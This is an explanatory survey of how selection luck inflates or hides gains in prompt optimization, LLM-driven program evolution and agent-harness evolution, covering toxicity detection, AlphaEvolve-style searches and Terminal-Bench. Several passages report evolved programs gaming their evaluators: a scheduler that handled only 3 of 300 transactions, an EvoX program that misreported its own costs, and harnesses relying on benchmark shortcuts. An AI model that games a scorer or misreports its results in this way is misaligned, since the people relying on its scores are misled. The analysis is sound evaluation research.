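The lowest of several noisy scores is too low on average, for the same reason that the highest is too high. Suppose a detector has a true accuracy of 80% in each of six languages, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of six such measurements is on average 1.27 standard deviations below the true accuracy, which gives 80 − 1.27 × 2, or about 77.5%. If one language is far worse than the rest, it almost always has the lowest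 score, and the bias nearly disappears.

A gain in the worst-group score can therefore be wrong in either direction:

| True accuracy with the old prompt | True accuracy with the new prompt | True gain | Average measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in one language, 80% in five | 80% in all six | +10 | +7.5 |
| 80% in all six | 78% in one language, 90% in five | −2 | +0.5 |

Picking the best of many prompts then adds the usual upward bias. The worst-group score can also hide a real gain, because once the worst group improves enough, another group becomes the worst. The group that was worst at the start always gains at least as much as the worst-group score does.

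### Toxicity detection in six languages

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) measures these effects on three sets of labelled texts. CivilComments contains online comments, grouped in the paper by eight identities that the comments mention. The multilingual toxicity set contains comments in six languages. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences from ten genres, labelled by whether one sentence contradicts the other. All three measure task accuracy, though the group scores on the toxicity sets are also relevant to fairness.

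The main model was Gemma 3 12B. Several optimizers, including GEPA, produced new prompts for it. Eleven one-line edits of the starting prompt changed only how strict the prompt was. The score was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each of two classes, such as toxic and harmless comments.

Marchenko and Somov estimated the largest gain that luck alone would produce, using a method similar to that of Giummarra and colleagues. They removed each prompt's observed gain and resampled the test examples, but they used the same resampled examples for every prompt, which preserves the correlation between the prompts' errors. Gains below are in percentage points.

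| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain from luck | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Chance of the observed gain from luck alone | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |
| Best optimizer gain for the initially worst group | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

Only the MultiNLI gain is clearly more than luck. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts improved the worst-group score by less than luck alone would on average, and no prompt significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test set.

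Luck affects the worst-group score more than the overall score because each group contains only some of the examples. On all three sets, the best gain expected from luck was about three times as large for the worst-group score as for overall balanced accuracy. Marchenko and Somov isolated this effect by dividing the MultiNLI examples into random groups. Of the 22 optimizer prompts, 17 showed significant gains with all the examples together, but none did with ten random groups, even though the prompts and their answers were the same.

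The minimum was biased downward most on CivilComments, by 1.3 points, because several identities had similar scores. The observed worst group stayed the worst in only 47% of resamples there, compared with over 90% on the other two sets, where the bias was about 0.1 points.

#### The hidden gain in Amharic

On the multilingual set, the starting prompt had its lowest accuracy in Amharic, at 72.1%. One GEPA prompt raised this to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. With the same prompt, German accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, a drop that was not significant after correction for the number of languages. German then had the lowest score, so the worst-group gain was 74.5 − 72.1 = 2.4 points.

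The Amharic gain did not come merely from labelling more comments as toxic. The GEPA prompt caught 85% of the toxic Amharic comments and wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless ones, while the best one-line edit caught 76% and wrongly flagged 30%. Selection bias from focusing on Amharic is not a serious concern either, because Marchenko and Somov had named it as the likely worst language before collecting the data. But the 6.1-point gain is the highest of nine optimizer gains for Amharic, so it is probably somewhat overstated.

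The gain also did not carry over to other models. With the same prompt, balanced accuracy in Amharic fell by 3.4 points on GPT-4o-mini and 2.0 on Qwen3-235B. On Gemma, four optimizer prompts had produced significant gains for the initially worst group, two in Amharic and two on MultiNLI. None of those gains held on either of the other models. Of the eight results from testing the four prompts on two models, three were significant losses, all on MultiNLI.

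Marchenko and Somov conclude that the optimizers fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular errors, since a gain due to luck would shrink towards zero but not become a significant loss. This argument is strong for the two MultiNLI prompts but weaker for Amharic, where the losses were not significant after correction and the comparison between models uses the same Gemma scores that made the prompts stand out. Testing Gemma on new Amharic comments would show how much of the 6.1 points was luck.

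#### Did the optimizers miss a better prompt?

An optimizer might also find a good prompt but fail to return it because its validation scores are noisy. Marchenko and Somov checked this in 12 runs on the multilingual set by testing the candidates that each run did not return on 1,000 examples. They had predicted that the optimizers missed at least 2 points of worst-group accuracy on average.

The simple calculation subtracts the test score of the prompt that the optimizer returned from the highest test score among the candidates. It gave a missed gain of 0.021, or 2.1 points, which seems to confirm the prediction but is biased upwards because it uses the highest of 5 to 17 noisy scores.

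They also cross-fitted the comparison between the best candidate and the returned prompt, averaging over 200 random splits into halves. The missed gain was then −0.1 points (95% interval −1.1 to +1.1), so the 2.1 points were mostly or entirely luck, and the prediction failed.

The cross-fitted figure slightly underestimates how much the best candidate could have added. The returned prompt is one of the candidates, so the true missed gain cannot be negative, and a choice based on 500 examples in six languages will often overlook the best one. In one run of the optimizer ProTeGi, the cross-fitted gain was 4.7 points, but a single run is too noisy to tell whether the chosen candidate was really better than the returned prompt.

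## Evolving programs against plain random sampling

A search can also rewrite a computer program. A language model proposes new versions, and the system keeps those that score best. Such searches have produced new mathematical results, but many of the search methods are elaborate. A simpler way to spend the same money is to ask the model for many separate programs and keep the best. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the search method from the effect of the number of attempts. All the experiments in this section measure task performance, not alignment.

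### How program evolution works

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its loop:

1. The system keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem.
2. A language model reads some of the better programs and writes altered versions.
3. An evaluator, which the user typically provides, runs and scores each new program.
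4. The best programs become the starting points for further changes.

The circle-packing problem, for example, is to fit 26 circles with the largest possible total radius into a square with sides of length 1. Each program outputs the position and radius of every circle. The evaluator checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, then adds up the radii.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) introduced an openly available system of the same kind. It has tens of settings, which control things like which earlier programs the model sees. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether this machinery helps, and compared it with two baselines:

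- **Independent sampling** is best-of-N applied to programs, with the same prompt for every draw.
- **Conditioned sampling** works in batches of 20. From the second batch on, the prompt also contains three programs from the previous batch and their scores. The method picks these three at random from the programs that ran without errors, so it builds on earlier work but doesn't favour high scorers. It starts afresh after ten batches and keeps the best program overall.

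### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 of model use on each of nine problems previously attempted with AlphaEvolve. All methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained few hints.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
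| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Max–min distance ratio | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
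| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve matched or beat independent sampling on seven problems and conditioned sampling on five. Ties are included in all four counts. The table therefore suggests that ShinkaEvolve and conditioned sampling performed about equally well, and that independent sampling did somewhat worse.

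ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. Gideoni and colleagues did estimate how often the baselines would reach ShinkaEvolve's score with different draws. If c of n sampled programs reach it and the budget pays for k programs, the chance that at least one of the k does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 2,000 programs reach the score and the budget pays for 1,000, the chance is 75%. But this treats ShinkaEvolve's score as fixed, so it leaves out the luck in that single run.

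Hints in the prompt can also distort a comparison. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and advice such as putting larger circles in the middle. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, since a split at least this uneven would happen 40% of the time if the prompts were equally good. The baselines, however, found worse packings with the hints (2.626 and 2.621) than with the minimal prompt.

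How people set up a problem can matter more than the prompt or the search. AlphaEvolve had improved the record on the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so programs could search a larger family of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482.

The winner's curse does not inflate any of these scores because they contain no measurement error. A valid packing has the same total radius whether it was the first attempt or the best of 2,000. Luck affects only whether a run finds a good packing. A record therefore needs no held-out score, but a claim that one method finds better records than another still needs equal budgets and repeated runs.

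### Agent designs for a mathematics contest

Scores are much noisier when the program is an agent design, meaning code that determines how to query a language model and combine its answers. Gideoni and colleagues searched for designs that answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Their data had 30 questions per year, and a design could query GPT-4.1 nano up to ten times per question.

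The searches chose designs by their accuracy on the 2024 questions, averaged over three runs, and then tested the winners on the 2025 questions. ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 designs, independent sampling 50, and an older system called ADAS up to 90. The baseline was majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

Every searched design lost more than 10 points between validation and test, while majority voting lost about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, and majority voting's loss roughly measures how much harder, because no search had chosen it for its score. The rest of the searched designs' loss, roughly 5 points or more, comes from the search.

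Luck could account for most of this. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that each question needs more than 60 runs to bring the standard deviation of a design's accuracy down to 0.5 points. With three runs, it would be about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good designs would then score about 5 points too high (2.25 × 2.2). Real differences between designs would reduce that figure, while a design that happens to suit the 2024 questions would lose further points in 2025.

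Gideoni and colleagues then ran each chosen design ten times. The validation scores of all the searched designs fell on the same questions, so luck between runs had inflated the original scores. Independent sampling had looked best of the searches in those original scores. After the ten runs, ShinkaEvolve's design beat the one from independent sampling with a probability of 0.49, or about even odds. This compares two particular designs, so it doesn't settle which method finds better designs on average.

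### Evaluation cascades

An evaluation cascade tests every candidate design briefly, then tests only the promising ones further. Suppose a search produces 50 designs and collects 90 answers from each (three runs of 30 questions), then 300 new answers from each of the best ten. The total is 4,500 + 3,000 = 7,500 answers, half of the 15,000 needed to collect 300 from every design. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a similar scheme and also estimate that it halves the amount of evaluation needed.

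The finalists were selected partly through luck in the first round, so the final choice should use only the new answers. Even then, the standard deviation with ten runs per question is about 1.2 points, so the best of ten equally good designs would appear 1.9 points better than it is. The reported score should therefore come from fresh runs, preferably on held-out questions.

*EvoAlloc* (2026) runs the same kind of search but uses less compute in the first round. It tries each design once on 8 of the 30 AIME questions, then decides whether to run the full evaluation. Each answer is worth 12.5 points, so this round can easily reject a good design. The search and the final evaluation use the same 30 questions, so the final score is a selection score. The original ShinkaEvolve experiment avoided this by testing its designs on contests from two other years.

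Noise can also reorder candidates on mathematical tasks if the score depends on running time. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) split a budget of 200 programs among up to ten separate ShinkaEvolve runs and timed the winners again on new problem instances. The new ranking differed from the one in the search several times.

#### The probability of dominance

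Gideoni and colleagues propose choosing among finalists by their probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a design scores higher than one run of each of its rivals. An analyst can estimate it by repeatedly drawing one recorded run at random from each design and counting how often each design wins, splitting ties equally.

They illustrate the idea with a consistent design that always scores 20% and an erratic one that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The erratic design has the higher average, 20.8%, but the consistent one scores higher in 90% of comparisons. The better choice depends on the use, as in the dispute over win rate and average reward in best-of-N. A company that runs the design every day and wants as many correct answers as possible should choose the erratic design.

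Independent sampling with a cascade and the probability of dominance found a design that beat every design from the noisier searches. That design performed about as well as majority voting over ten answers, which takes a few lines of code and no search.

### Dividing the budget between searching and rescoring

Evaluations both guide the search and determine the final choice, but a cascade does not distinguish between these uses. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a budget between them. The study used ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search strategy as it runs, to propose about 80 agent designs per run. Four benchmarks covered question answering, fact checking and instruction following. Each had 300 items for the search and about 300 held-out items for testing the chosen design.

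Their own method, EvalAlloc, works as follows:

1. It tests the first ten designs on all 300 search items.
2. It tests each later design on 60 items, of which 54 are the same for every design. These are items that some of the first ten designs got right and others got wrong.
3. A statistical model fitted to the first ten designs predicts each later design's results on the other 240 items, so that all scores are on the same scale.
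4. After the search, it compares all the designs on 30 items, the best 30 on 60, the best 15 on 120 and the best 8 on all 300. It reuses earlier results and runs only the missing tests.

Each cell below gives the average held-out score, followed by the number of evaluations as a share of the number needed to test every proposal on all 300 items.

| Evaluation plan | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
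| None, return the last design | 50.4, 0% | 59.1, 0% |
| Final choice only | 67.8, 22% | 64.0, 23% |
| Random half of the items | 69.1, 42% | 68.9, 49% |
| Cascade | 69.5, 47% | 70.1, 56% |
| All items | 69.7, 84% | 70.9, 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8, 44% | 72.3, 46% |

EvalAlloc scored 1.1 and 1.4 points higher than full evaluation. Judging by the spread across the three runs per setting, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.4 and 1.9 points. The results therefore show that half the evaluations can produce equally good designs, but not that they produce better ones.

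With ShinkaEvolve, leaving out EvalAlloc's final rescoring stage cut the cost from 44% to 27% and lowered the average score by 1.7 points. The search therefore used about three fifths of EvalAlloc's budget. A larger search budget did not consistently help. On one benchmark, results were best when the search used 30% of the cost of full evaluation, and 20% did about as well.

The choice of items also matters. Luo and colleagues replayed earlier searches in which every design had a score on all 300 items, and looked at pairs of designs whose scores were within 3 points of each other. Scoring each design on a separate random set of 60 items put 63% of these pairs in the right order. Using the same random items for every design, so that shared errors cancel out, raised this to 65%, and using the same informative items raised it to 73%.

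### One run or forty

All these plans rescore candidates within a search, but the search may have been lucky too. Papers usually report one run of an evolution system, or at most three. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. The systems were AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve (an open version of AlphaEvolve) and EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for choosing which programs to build on.

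From the 40 recorded runs, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs. With n runs sorted from worst to best, the chance that run i is the best of k runs chosen at random is

C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The expected best score is the average of all the scores, each weighted by its chance of being the highest in the sample. If four runs score 10, 12, 13 and 20, the expected score is 13.75 for one run, 16.3 for the best of two and 20 for the best of four.

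Rankings can reverse because extra runs raise the best score more for methods with more variable scores. Suppose method A averages 50 with a standard deviation of 2, and method B averages 48 with a standard deviation of 4. If scores are normally distributed, A's expected best score is 2 points higher than B's after one run, almost the same after four, and 2.3 points lower after forty.

The table shows two tasks where the order changed. The Cloudcast task is to plan cheap data transfers between cloud regions. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Each cell gives the expected best score of one run, followed by the best of forty. Higher scores are better.

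| System | Cloudcast (× 10⁻³) | Heilbronn (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50, 1.59 | 3.039, 3.498 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33, 1.52 | 2.931, 3.388 |
| EvoX | 1.19, 1.82 | 2.955, 3.523 |

EvoX went from last to first on Cloudcast and from second to first on Heilbronn. But the figure for 40 runs is the highest score among them, so each change in rank depends on a single run per system. Another 40 runs could reverse EvoX's 0.7% lead on Heilbronn.

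#### When more runs find flaws in the scorer

The best program from 40 runs can also be one that exploits the evaluator. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times the best earlier result. It scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator did not check that the rest were scheduled. Two of the 40 runs found this trick, so it would have had a 5% chance of appearing in a study with one run and a 15% chance in a study with three.

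The exploit also distorts the single-run average, where AdaEvolve ranked first with 4,766 against 4,255 and 4,229 for the other two systems. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,000, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, below both of the other systems.

The Cloudcast result may have a similar problem. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) audited 600 runs with the same set-up and found that the top EvoX program on Cloudcast misreported its own transfer costs. An exact score is therefore correct only if the evaluator checks the whole task.

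Visible test cases have a milder effect. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) let coding agents evolve programs that filter noisy signals, with and without access to the evaluator's code. Access raised the average score by 0.093 on the original test signals, about 0.05 on new signals of the same kinds and 0.009 on new kinds of signal, so about half of the apparent gain was specific to the original signals.

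### What counts as an equal budget

Researchers can match methods on several kinds of budget, and each one leaves something out.

| Equal budget | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Samples (programs proposed) | Longer prompts, retries and extra model calls |
| Tokens | Price differences between models, and the cost of running the programs |
| Evaluations | The cost of writing candidates, and differences in cost between evaluations |
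| Money | Waiting time, and later price changes |
| Time | How much hardware each method uses in parallel |

Compute budgets for program evolution are usually counted in samples, which favours evolution over independent sampling because each of its samples uses more tokens. Evolution's prompts contain earlier programs, so in the October study one proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal tokens, independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts as evolution.

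Oved and colleagues compared each of the three evolution systems with independent sampling on all five tasks, for 15 comparisons in total. At equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of them and by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn task. They conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of the accounting.

Their own figures suggest a weaker conclusion. After they removed the exploits, evolution's average lead was 8.5% at equal proposals and 6.9% at equal tokens, so counting tokens instead of proposals reduced the lead by only about a fifth. The audit had a much larger effect, since it cut AdaEvolve's score on transaction scheduling from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of sampling.

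A lead below 5% can be important. Evolution led by 1 to 4% on circle packing, where AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record by 0.07%. The comparison also stopped when the pool of independent samples ran out, while evolution was still improving. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks when both methods used the same number of tokens.

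Switching units changed the ranking more clearly in the signal-filtering experiments of Ai and colleagues. Their system, EvoTrias, needs more tokens because it uses a full coding agent for each proposal. The scores below are averages over three runs.

| System | 50 proposals each | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EvoTrias | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| EvoX | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| AdaEvolve | 0.696 | 0.727 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.637 | 0.664 |

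When the methods used the same number of tokens, AdaEvolve made 131 proposals instead of 50 and overtook EvoX. EvoTrias's lead over AdaEvolve shrank from 0.037 to 0.006, and the remaining lead is about the same size as the standard deviation between EvoTrias runs.

Evaluations also differ in how many tokens they use. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% as many evaluations as the full plan but 65% as many tokens. Luo and colleagues found that better designs tended to use more tokens per item, so a method that concentrates its tests on the best designs uses more tokens per test.

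Comparing methods at equal running time favours those that can run in parallel. On the nine mathematical problems, the two baselines took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about ten, although all three cost the same. Gideoni and colleagues also gave each method 24 hours on ten machine-learning competitions. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, an evolution system built for such competitions, on six of them, but independent sampling beat AIDE on only two.

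The right unit for comparing methods is whichever resource limits the user. A team with a fixed budget for model use should compare methods by cost, and one that pays for a laboratory test of every candidate should compare by number of evaluations. Reporting tokens, evaluations and time together lets readers make the comparison they need.

### Searches that beat equal-budget sampling

Independent sampling does worst on problems where a good solution takes many small improvements, such as Heilbronn. With Gideoni and colleagues' $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve scored 7% higher than independent sampling on Heilbronn, but conditioned sampling scored higher still. This suggests that the benefit comes from building on earlier programs and not from the rest of the evolutionary method. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) similarly reports that a simple method of repeatedly editing the best verified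 program outperformed both repeated sampling and training the model.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, isolated the effect of always editing the best candidate so far instead of always editing the original. Both versions of the search had the same maximum number of evaluations. The 1,750 pre-registered runs mostly used prompts but also included two programming tasks. Across seven tasks, editing the best candidate gave held-out accuracy that was on average 24 points higher than editing the original.

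That is a large effect on held-out data, so luck in selection does not explain it. But Yang and Shi point out that their tasks favour methods that accumulate rules. On most of them, the original prompt or program omitted rules or label names that the search had to learn from errors, and the model saw only a few of them each round. A task that the model can solve in one attempt would gain less.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Over ten runs of 64 proposals each, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. Both methods had the same number of proposals but not necessarily the same number of tokens, so prompting alone may have received less compute.

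#### A search that learns from its trials

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger counterexample. Its method, DERL, searches for the reward formula used to train a language model. In the comparison on the GSM8K maths problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote formulas that combined four simple checks, such as whether the answer was correct and whether it was in the required format. Each formula was used to train a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each trained model's accuracy on validation problems then served as the reward for training the formula-writing model, so its later formulas could improve.

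The random search used the same formula writer without training it. Each search tried eight formulas in each of seven rounds, for 56 training runs. The researchers then trained a new model with each search's chosen formula and tested it on held-out problems.

| Reward formula | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only, no search | 75.8% |
| Random search | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, shown the previous round's scores | 77.2% |
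| DERL | 79.2% |

Selection luck probably doesn't explain DERL's 2.7-point lead over random search. The average held-out accuracy of all eight models in a round rose from 75.1% to 78.3% under DERL, while under random search it fell from 76.1% to 74.8%. Random search also had more chances to benefit from a lucky score, because it chose its winner from all 56 formulas and DERL chose only from the last eight.

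Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the full comparison with new searches, but DERL reached 79.2% with four formulas per round and 78.9% with six. The four-formula version beat the random search with half as many training runs.

The comparison with the plain reward is less fair, because the plain reward's result came without any search. Cheng and colleagues did not train 57 times with the plain reward and keep the run that did best on the validation problems. DERL's lead over random search is good evidence that learning from earlier trials helped, but its 3.4-point gain over the plain reward may partly reflect its larger budget.

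## Evolving agent harnesses on Terminal-Bench

A harness is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent: the prompts, the tools it can call, its memory, and the code that controls each step. Harness evolution rewrites these parts automatically while the model's weights stay fixed. All the results in this section measure task success, not alignment.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a search much like program evolution. In each round, a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses, looks for the causes of failed attempts and writes new harnesses. The fixed model then runs in each new harness on the search tasks. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

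Much of this work uses Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, such as compiling software or recovering a damaged database. An attempt succeeds if it passes unit tests, which are small programs that check the result. With Claude Opus 4.6, the evolved harness of Lee and colleagues solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for a hand-built harness that the search started from. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with GPT-5.4. Ten rounds of evolution raised success from 69.7% to 77.0%, starting from a harness whose only tool ran shell commands.

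### Two faults in the earlier evaluations

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that such studies lack a baseline that uses the same number of attempts as the search to solve the tasks directly, and that they took their final scores on the tasks that had guided the search. The 76.4% and 77.0% are therefore selection scores.

Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks because the tasks are expensive and too few to split without weakening the search. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) later reused all 89 for the same reason. The objection to reusing tasks does not apply to Lee and colleagues' text classification result, where their harness scored 48.6% on separate test sets, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. Some newer studies use separate tasks for search and testing. For example, *VERSE* (2026) searches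 on 110 programming tasks, selects on 50 and tests on 107 more recent ones.

Luck between runs probably explains only part of the 7.3-point gain that Lin and colleagues report. They ran each task twice per round, so the standard deviation of a harness's score due to this luck is at most √(0.7 × 0.3 / 178), or 3.4 points. At that maximum, the highest score among ten equally good harnesses would be about 5.3 points too high on average. The actual excess is probably much smaller, because many tasks have the same result on every run.

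Edits that happen to suit these 89 tasks could explain the rest. When Lin and colleagues tried the finished harness on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, a gain of two tasks, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens. The harness also raised other models' scores by 2.3 to 10.1 points, but those tests used the same 89 tasks.

### Five attempts per task

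Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Each method started with the same minimal harness and could make five attempts per task. The results are averages over two runs.

- **Parallel sampling** is best-of-N with five attempts.
- **Sequential refinement** shows the model a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
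- **Harness evolution** attempts every task once per round and rewrites one shared harness between rounds. This is the method of Lin and colleagues, without a component that looks for ideas in outside sources.
- **Harness adaptation**, which Wang and colleagues call harness scaling, rewrites the harness separately for each task.

The table gives the average success rate over the three models, in percent. In the first experiment, the methods had no access to the unit tests. In the second, they could use the tests both as feedback and to choose what to return.

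| Method | Without tests | With tests, reported single-attempt score | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness adaptation | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, parallel sampling had the model pick its own best attempt and still gained 3.5 to 4.8 points on every model. Evolution without tests lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.6 points. The winner's curse cannot explain this drop, because evolution without tests keeps its last harness instead of selecting one by score. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's unreliable judgement of its own work.

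The budgets are equal only for these 89 tasks, because parallel sampling needs five more attempts on every new task. An evolved harness that matched parallel sampling would take much less compute to use, but this one did no better than the harness it started from.

### Single-attempt and any-attempt success

With tests, parallel sampling scores 82.0% and evolution 69.7%, but these figures measure different things. Parallel sampling returns any attempt that passes the unit tests, and the same tests then grade it, so 82.0% is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in five attempts. Evolution's 69.7% is the share it solved in a single attempt.

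If an agent solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The agent is no better at the task, and someone who can't tell which attempts succeeded would still get a correct result only 30% of the time.

Parallel sampling's lead over evolution shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.0 when both methods get credit for a task if any of five attempts succeeds. Nearly all of the remaining lead comes from the smallest model, with which sampling scored 74.1% and evolution 64.6%. Sampling led by 84.8% to 83.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 but trailed by 87.1% to 89.3% with GPT-5.4.

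In single attempts, evolution beat the initial harness by 2.1 points. This is a selection score, since evolution kept the harness that did best on these same tasks. The gain is also no larger than the changes that occur by chance. Wang and colleagues measured the initial harness in both experiments, and GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by 2.5 points, from 59.4% to 56.9%, although nothing had changed.

The comparison still shows that repeated attempts with an unchanged harness can produce the whole rise in any-attempt success. In practice, a programmer who already has tests for each task can let the agent retry until an attempt passes. Without such tests, the relevant figure for parallel sampling is 72.3%, not 82.0%.

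### The test on 34 new tasks

To see whether an evolved harness helps on new tasks, Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test.

| Model | Initial harness | Evolved harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

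Selection does not bias these gains, but 34 tasks give a very imprecise estimate. A later experiment helps to show how imprecise. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, compared two harnesses on all 89 tasks, with three runs each, and report a 95% interval of −1.1 to 12.4 points for the gain. That interval implies a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the gain varies as much from task to task in the smaller test, its standard error is

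3.4 × √(89/34) ≈ 5.6 points

The margin of error for one model is therefore about 11 points. For the average of three models, it is about 6 points if their errors are independent and 11 if they are perfectly correlated. The actual margin is probably in between, because the models ran on the same tasks but each had its own evolved harness.

The average of 0.0 therefore cannot rule out a true gain of 5 points, which would be worth having. Even the 7.3-point gain that Lin and colleagues reported is near the limit of what the test can rule out. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain would require about 330 tasks, almost four times as many as Terminal-Bench contains.

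Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods appear prone to severe overfitting, but these numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The single-attempt gain on the search tasks was only 2.1 points, so a fall to zero on new tasks is far smaller than the margin of error.

### Shortcuts and transfer

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) provides stronger evidence of overfitting. Ding, Lu and colleagues switched off the benchmark-specific shortcuts they found in evolved harnesses and measured how far the score fell. They also gave the original harness as much compute as the evolved one used. In 21 settings with statistically significant gains on the search tasks, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. The remainder is an upper limit on real improvement, because it may still include gains from undetected shortcuts and luck on the search tasks.

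Some of the shortcuts were extreme. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the harness evolved for a 0.8-billion-parameter model became a fixed program with a built-in list of where objects are usually found. It solved every search task without calling the model.

A held-out split does not always expose a shortcut. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, 21 of the 35 search questions had an option stating that one of the other options was correct but a stronger result could be proven. That option was always the right answer, and all three evolution methods in the study learned to choose it. The test questions had the same pattern. One evolved harness correctly answered all 53 questions that had the option, but only 22 of the 71 that did not.

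Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by evolving harnesses on 100 tasks from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and freezing the harnesses before testing them on Terminal-Bench. Their method adds reminders that appear only in certain situations. For example, an agent that is about to finish may see a reminder to check its work against the task's requirements.

Success on Terminal-Bench rose in all six combinations of model and starting harness, by 1.1 to 5.6 points and by 3.0 on average. The largest gain took DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 89.9% to 95.5%. The interval for this gain, used above, includes zero, and the gain is probably somewhat overstated because it is the largest of six. But all six combinations also improved on a second coding benchmark. The 12 results share tasks and models, so they are not independent, but they suggest that small transferable gains exist. A test on 34 tasks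 would usually miss gains of this size. The main comparisons do not include parallel sampling, so some of the improvement may come from extra compute spent on checking.

### Adapting the harness during a game

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why Terminal-Bench may be a poor test of the benefits of harness evolution. Agents already solve most of the tasks, and the remaining failures may come from the model rather than the harness. A shell tool and a basic prompt may also be enough for most solvable tasks.

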